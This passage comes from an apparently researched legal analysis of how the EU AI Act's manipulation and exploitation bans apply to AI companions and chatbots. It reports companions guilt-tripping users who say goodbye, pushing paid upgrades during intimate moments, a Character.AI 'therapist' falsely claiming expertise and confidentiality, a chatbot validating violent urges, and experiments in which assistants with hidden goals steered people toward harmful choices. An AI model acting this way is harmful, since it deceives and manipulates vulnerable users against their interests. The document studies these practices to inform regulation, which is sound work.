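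Now suppose the company had tested the chatbot before release, stopped it from shaming users and limited how much exercise it could recommend. If these safeguards worked, dangerous exercise would no longer be reasonably likely and the ban would not apply. If the chatbot still shamed a user on rare occasions, the Commission would probably regard this as incidental. A line in the terms of use telling people to consult a doctor would not be enough, because the chatbot would keep pushing them just as hard.

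If the company had no safeguards but the worst likely result was sore muscles, the ban would not apply either, because the chatbot would be manipulating people without causing significant harm. The Commission reaches the same result for a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, since the long-term benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Article 5 does not mention weighing benefits against harms, so this reasoning is safest where the harm is minor.

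The harm could also have an external cause. If a user ignores the chatbot, enters a marathon because of a bet with friends and collapses, the chatbot did not cause the harm. An undiagnosed heart condition is different, because the company can foresee that some users will have one, even though it cannot know which users. It could hardly call the resulting heart attack unforeseeable.

Changing other facts would make the case easier or harder to prove. If the chatbot targeted 14-year-olds and exploited their insecurity, the exploitation ban could apply, and an authority would not have to prove that the chatbot impaired their ability to decide. If the chatbot had instead mistakenly told one user that runners do not need water, there would be no pattern of manipulation. The company still could not safely rely on the exclusion for hallucinations, because the chatbot gives health advice.

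### Does the ban leave too much manipulation lawful?

Boine (2025), in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, argues that the Act's provisions on manipulation are "critically under-inclusive". She objects mainly to the conditions on technique. She considers the focus on subliminal techniques outdated and criticises the Act's assumptions about human rationality. She would read the Act's wording more broadly and define manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". The Commission's wide definitions of subliminal and purposeful techniques partly address this criticism, but they are not binding.

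They do not address the harm threshold, which leaves another gap. Suppose a system secretly uses a voter's fears to change her vote. She has not decided freely, but she is not ill or injured and has lost no money. The Commission accepts that broader harm to society can compound these individual harms, but it does not clearly treat harm to democracy as sufficient by itself. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly notes that political profiling could have a "significant effect" on citizens, a test used in data protection law, without causing significant harm.

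One solution would be to recognise more kinds of harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports a 2022 proposal by Franklin and others to add harm to people's autonomy and harm to their time. Adding harm to autonomy would make the manipulation ban's harm threshold almost meaningless, because an authority that has proved an appreciable impairment has already proved harm to autonomy. Adding harm to time would avoid this problem and help people who lose hours every night to an app they want to quit, but authorities would need a way to distinguish them from people who enjoy using it.

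The Commission reads the bans narrowly mainly because they carry the heaviest fines. This reason is only partly convincing, since the Act only sets maximum fines and authorities must consider the circumstances when deciding the amount. A small fine could be proportionate for a less harmful practice. But a ban also keeps a product off the market, which is a drastic response to manipulation that wastes someone's evening or loses them a few euros.

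Defenders of the threshold can also point to other EU laws that apply alongside Article 5 and do not require significant harm, though each has its own limits.

| Law | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UCPD | Misleading and aggressive practices by traders | Consumers' transactional decisions only |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Unfair or misleading processing of personal data | No protection where a system processes no personal data |
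| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Deceptive or manipulative interfaces | Online platforms only, and only where the GDPR does not apply |
| Political advertising regulation | Targeting online political adverts without explicit consent | Political advertising only |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer products that endanger physical or mental health | Safety risks only |

The GDPR is probably the most important of these for personalised manipulation, which usually depends on personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of the Irish data protection authority's finding that TikTok had used deceptive design to nudge children towards public settings. The authority could act under the GDPR's fairness principle without showing anything like the harm required by Article 5 of the AI Act. TikTok has challenged the findings, and the case is pending before the CJEU.

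The other laws do not fully close the gap. According to The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Leiser argues that the Digital Services Act prohibits superficial "dark patterns", or manipulative designs, but that it and the EU's consumer and data protection laws may miss deception embedded deeper in a system. Some designs slowly change what users want, and an authority looking at a single screen or purchase may find nothing wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum also gives the example of an AI system that manipulates a surgeon into operating in a particular way. Consumer law would not apply, because the surgeon is not making a transactional decision as a consumer. If the patient suffered no significant harm, Article 5 would not apply either.

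## Applying the test to AI companions, and enforcing it

An AI companion is a chatbot marketed for ongoing, relationship-like interaction with its user. Companions are a hard case for the two bans because the emotional attachment users want may also harm them. Many users enjoy the conversations, a single message rarely does much damage, and any harm tends to build up over months.

### The two companions in the Guidelines

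The European Commission gives two examples of AI companions in its Guidelines. In paragraph 88, an app imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions, and uses emotional cues to influence what its users feel and think. Users become emotionally dependent on it and behave as if addicted, which could lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to other people. The companion in paragraph 134 is also engaging, but it falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause serious harm.

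In a 2026 study, the SciencesPo law clinic DIGILAW Clinique and the European consumer organisation BEUC conclude that the first app differs in its ability to create dependence and addiction. They object that this distinction allows manipulation up to a certain point. They are right, but the Commission had little choice, because Article 5 itself bans manipulation only where significant harm is involved.

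To tell the two apart, an authority would need to know what happens to heavy users of the app, such as whether they sleep less or stop seeing friends. It would also matter how the app responds when someone tries to leave or mentions suicide, and what the company did once its own data showed a problem.

The same app can resemble both examples, depending on whether the authority looks at its average user or its heaviest users. If the company advertises to lonely people, they are the obvious group to judge the app by, and there are many of them. In an EU-wide survey, 13% of respondents had felt lonely most or all of the time in the previous four weeks.

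The wording of paragraph 88 is also looser than the Act's. It describes an app "potentially causing" significant harm, whereas Article 5 requires harm to be at least reasonably likely. The difference matters because suicide is rare. An app with 20 million users that drove one in a million to suicide would cause 20 deaths, although the risk to any one user would be tiny. Article 5 does not specify whether to assess the likelihood of harm for one user or across all users. The Commission's example of a well-being chatbot suggests assessing it across all users, since it is enough that "certain users" will foreseeably follow the dangerous advice.

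### What BEUC and the law clinic found

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. They invented three users. Mark wanted a girlfriend-like experience and talked to Replika. Maya asked a "therapist" on Character.AI for advice on her mental health and a violent relationship. Anna, a minor, used My AI. The testers held unscripted conversations of about 30 minutes over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026.

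Replika quickly took on the role of Mark's girlfriend, although he was using its "friend" mode. It gave him points for every message and virtual coins for coming back each day. It prompted him to buy the paid version more often when the conversation was emotionally or sexually intense. When Mark mentioned in a romantic conversation that he sometimes wanted to beat women, the chatbot validated his feelings, but it did send helplines when he confirmed suicidal thoughts.

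Character.AI's "therapist" claimed professional expertise, despite the site's disclaimers. It promised Maya that their conversations would stay confidential, even when there were signs of serious harm. It offered her no domestic violence hotline, and its tone did not change when she mentioned that a child was in danger. The service sent reminder emails after she had been inactive for a while. My AI was much more careful. It refused to flirt with Anna and referred her to trusted adults and crisis services, though it sometimes ended conversations abruptly while she was in distress.

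The study argues that AI companions breach the manipulation ban by design, because they use purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm. It argues more cautiously that they might also breach the exploitation ban by targeting people because of their age or their social and economic situation.

The tests best support the part about techniques. A chatbot that poses as a therapist gives false information about itself, and selling upgrades at moments of intimacy looks like a way of exploiting attachment. But Mark, Maya and Anna are invented users, so the tests did not show any real person's behaviour being distorted or anyone being harmed. The testers acknowledge that using invented users may weaken or exaggerate the effects. Each chatbot was also tested with only one of the three, so some differences between the apps may come from the conversations.

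The most useful finding on children is that Character.AI and My AI turned away a tester who gave an age below their limits, but accepted the same email address once the tester claimed to be older. Replika blocked the address. A company with a check as weak as Character.AI's or My AI's could hardly argue that it did not foresee children using its companion, although an authority would still have to show that the companion exploited their age.

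SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC think several unclear terms stand in the way of applying the bans:

- what counts as a "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" technique
- when a system "exploits" a vulnerability
- which harms count, and when they become "significant"

They accept that psychological harm counts, but want the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harmful even without physical injury. Under the Guidelines, psychological harm can already be enough, but it is unclear whether dependence counts if the user is otherwise well.

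Besides excluding loneliness, the exploitation ban may not cover vulnerability that develops through using a companion. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* introduces the idea of "emergent vulnerabilities", which arise through a user's ongoing interactions with a chatbot. A man with a job and plenty of friends may become vulnerable only after months with a companion, and even then he may not fit any of the Act's categories.

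### Chatbots that mirror their users

Joshua Krook argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the ban is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up slowly. People tend to like and trust those who share their emotions, and a chatbot can pick up a user's mood and reflect it back. Krook calls the resulting trust false, because the chatbot feels nothing and its maker profits from keeping the user engaged. If the user is in despair, the chatbot may reinforce that despair over weeks of conversations that each seem insignificant.

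Krook's main example is a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. He was already very anxious about the climate, and the chatbot reportedly reinforced his pessimism. His widow believes he would still be alive without it. Krook thinks companies can now foresee such harm because the cases are public, but he doubts anyone could attribute the death to the chatbot alone.

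That doubt could be decisive if the widow sued for compensation. It matters less under Article 5, because an authority can act against harm that is reasonably likely without proving why one man died. Krook cites a British inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old to whom Instagram and Pinterest had recommended over 20,000 images and videos related to depression and self-harm. The coroner found that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death. The inquest shows that an official can assess the combined effect of material when each item might be harmless on its own, although it is not a ruling on EU law.

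With mirroring, it is harder to establish what the user would otherwise have decided. A chatbot that agrees with its user mostly strengthens inclinations he already has, so the company can always argue that he would have done the same without it. Mirroring is also not manipulative in itself, since good listeners do it too. An authority would have a better case if the chatbot kept agreeing after the user had announced a dangerous plan.

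Krook also doubts that labels help. The Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, and the Commission considers this a way to reduce the risk of deception. But people can become attached to something they know is a machine. In one Meta-funded study, participants were more likely to trust an application when they knew they were dealing with AI. A label is therefore weak evidence that a companion is safe.

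### Experiments on manipulation

Researchers have begun to run the controlled experiments needed to test the counterfactual. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI assistants and had them discuss financial and emotional decisions. One assistant was neutral. The other two had hidden goals, and one of these also had a set of psychological tactics.

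In the financial decisions, about 62% of people using the manipulative assistant without the added tactics shifted towards harmful options, compared with 36% of those using the neutral assistant. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Adding the tactics made almost no difference.

The experiment is good evidence that manipulation can change typical people's decisions, but much weaker evidence about any individual. If the manipulation deterred nobody from the harmful financial options, more than half of those who shifted towards them would have done so with the neutral assistant too. The experiment also does not establish significant harm, because participants responded to scenarios and had nothing of their own at stake.

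*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes in six popular companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of anger or curiosity, not enjoyment.

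These results are relevant to the technique and, if courts read "decision" broadly, to the decision to keep chatting. They do not show that the replies impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, since an annoyed user may fully understand what the app is doing. A few extra minutes of chatting are not significant harm either.

Evidence on harm is less conclusive. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned a type of chatbot and conversation, but chose how much time to spend. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Heavy use may have caused this, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

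The companies hold most of the missing evidence. They know how long people stay after saying goodbye and which design changes increased that time, so enforcement depends largely on who can demand the data.

### Who can enforce the bans, and since when

Under Article 113 of the Act, the two bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules on penalties since 2 August 2025. The rules on market surveillance, which give authorities their powers to investigate, have applied only since 2 August 2026. Companies therefore had to obey the bans for 18 months before the system for enforcing them was fully in place. The amendments of July 2026 did not suspend the existing bans, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

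Which authority supervises an AI companion depends on how the company built it. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give a larger role to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

| The companion | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| Uses a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group | The AI Office, with exceptions, particularly for sectors that have their own supervisors |
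| Is part of a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
| Uses another company's model and is not part of such a platform | A national market surveillance authority |

Snapchat's My AI belongs in the second row because Snapchat, with 94.7 million average monthly users in the Union, counts as a very large platform. Which row applies to Replika and Character.AI depends on whose models they use. National authorities still supervise a separate business that deploys someone else's companion.

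The AI Office can request information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, impose fines and have a system withdrawn from the market. If a national authority asks it to act on a system that only the AI Office supervises, the Office should agree or explain its refusal within four months. For chatbots inside very large platforms, it should start from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. However, authorities can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

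Individuals and organisations can complain to the AI Office through an online tool, but only about systems under its exclusive competence. The European Commission asks them to describe the alleged infringement in detail and name the country where it happened. Complainants cannot remain anonymous, but people who work with AI companies can do so through a separate whistleblower tool. The Office may pass a complaint about a system it does not supervise to a national authority if the complainant consents. This helps because few users know whose model their companion runs on.

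No decision under either ban appears to be public yet. In May 2025, however, the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the AI companion Replika, EUR 5 million under data protection law. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data and had not checked their ages properly. The authority did not have to prove that Replika had changed anybody's behaviour.

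### The Commission's first review

The Act requires the European Commission to review the list of bans every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, published in May 2026, found no need to change the manipulation or exploitation ban for now.

The Commission consulted the public in the summer of 2025 and received 547 responses. Just over 10% proposed further bans, and several respondents raised dark patterns, addictive design and companions. The Commission replied that the two bans already cover the most harmful cases of dark patterns and addictive design, and may also cover companions that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities in a harmful way. It promised to monitor both areas. One member state asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should count as high-risk, and the Commission wants more evidence on those too.

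The consultation is weak evidence that people are satisfied with the list, because the Commission counted everyone who did not comment on the list as finding it sufficient. Most member states that took part in the discussions also saw no need for changes, but they said they had little experience with the bans.

The Commission also looked at 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database run by the OECD. It considered about 30% worth closer analysis, and about two thirds of those potentially concerned Article 5. The database relies mainly on media reports, which often lacked the details needed to apply the test. Such reports are also likely to miss a companion that slowly makes people dependent, because no single event makes the news.

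The Commission wants to see how member states interpret significant financial harm before deciding whether the bans are adequate for AI-assisted scams. More generally, it says a fuller evaluation requires at least a year of experience. Waiting is reasonable, but the lack of cases is weak evidence about whether the test works, because the enforcement rules did not yet apply. The next review is due in 2026.

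### The new bans on sexual material

The only gap the Commission identified concerned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It concluded that neither the manipulation ban nor the exploitation ban covers these systems, because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The harm can be severe, but it does not result from a decision that anyone was tricked into making.

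The legislators added two bans to Article 5 to close this gap. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gives their starting date as 2 December 2026. The first covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without valid consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence, for example for criminal investigations.

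Both depend on what a system generates. An authority does not have to prove that anyone's decision-making was impaired, that significant harm was likely, or what the person would otherwise have done. A provider breaks the rules if it intended its system to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer is liable only if it uses a system for the purpose of producing such material.

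Unlike the manipulation ban, the new bans thus make the provider's safeguards part of the prohibition. They could also apply to some companions. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC report that Character.AI lets users create chatbots based on real public figures. If a companion imitated a celebrity's voice in sexually explicit audio without her consent, an authority could use one of the new bans without asking how the audio affected the listener.

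The legislators could in theory write a similar ban for manipulation, for instance on companions that make users feel guilty for leaving. An authority could then test an app's replies without measuring their effect on anyone. But explicit images are easier to recognise than manipulative sentences. "I'll miss you" may be pressure from one companion and harmless politeness from another, and a company could easily replace a forbidden phrase with a new one.

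### The Digital Fairness Act

A planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, may be a better place for such rules. The Commission's proposal was expected in the second half of 2026, and Parliament and the Council would have to agree on it before it became law. In its plans for consumer policy up to 2030, the Commission identifies dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation as problems to address.

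SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC want the new law to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation in companions, and to stop AI from impersonating licensed professionals. The ban on impersonation would cover Character.AI's "therapist" without proof that it changed Maya's decisions or harmed her. A ban on "addictive" features would be harder to apply, since some people use a companion heavily because they like it.
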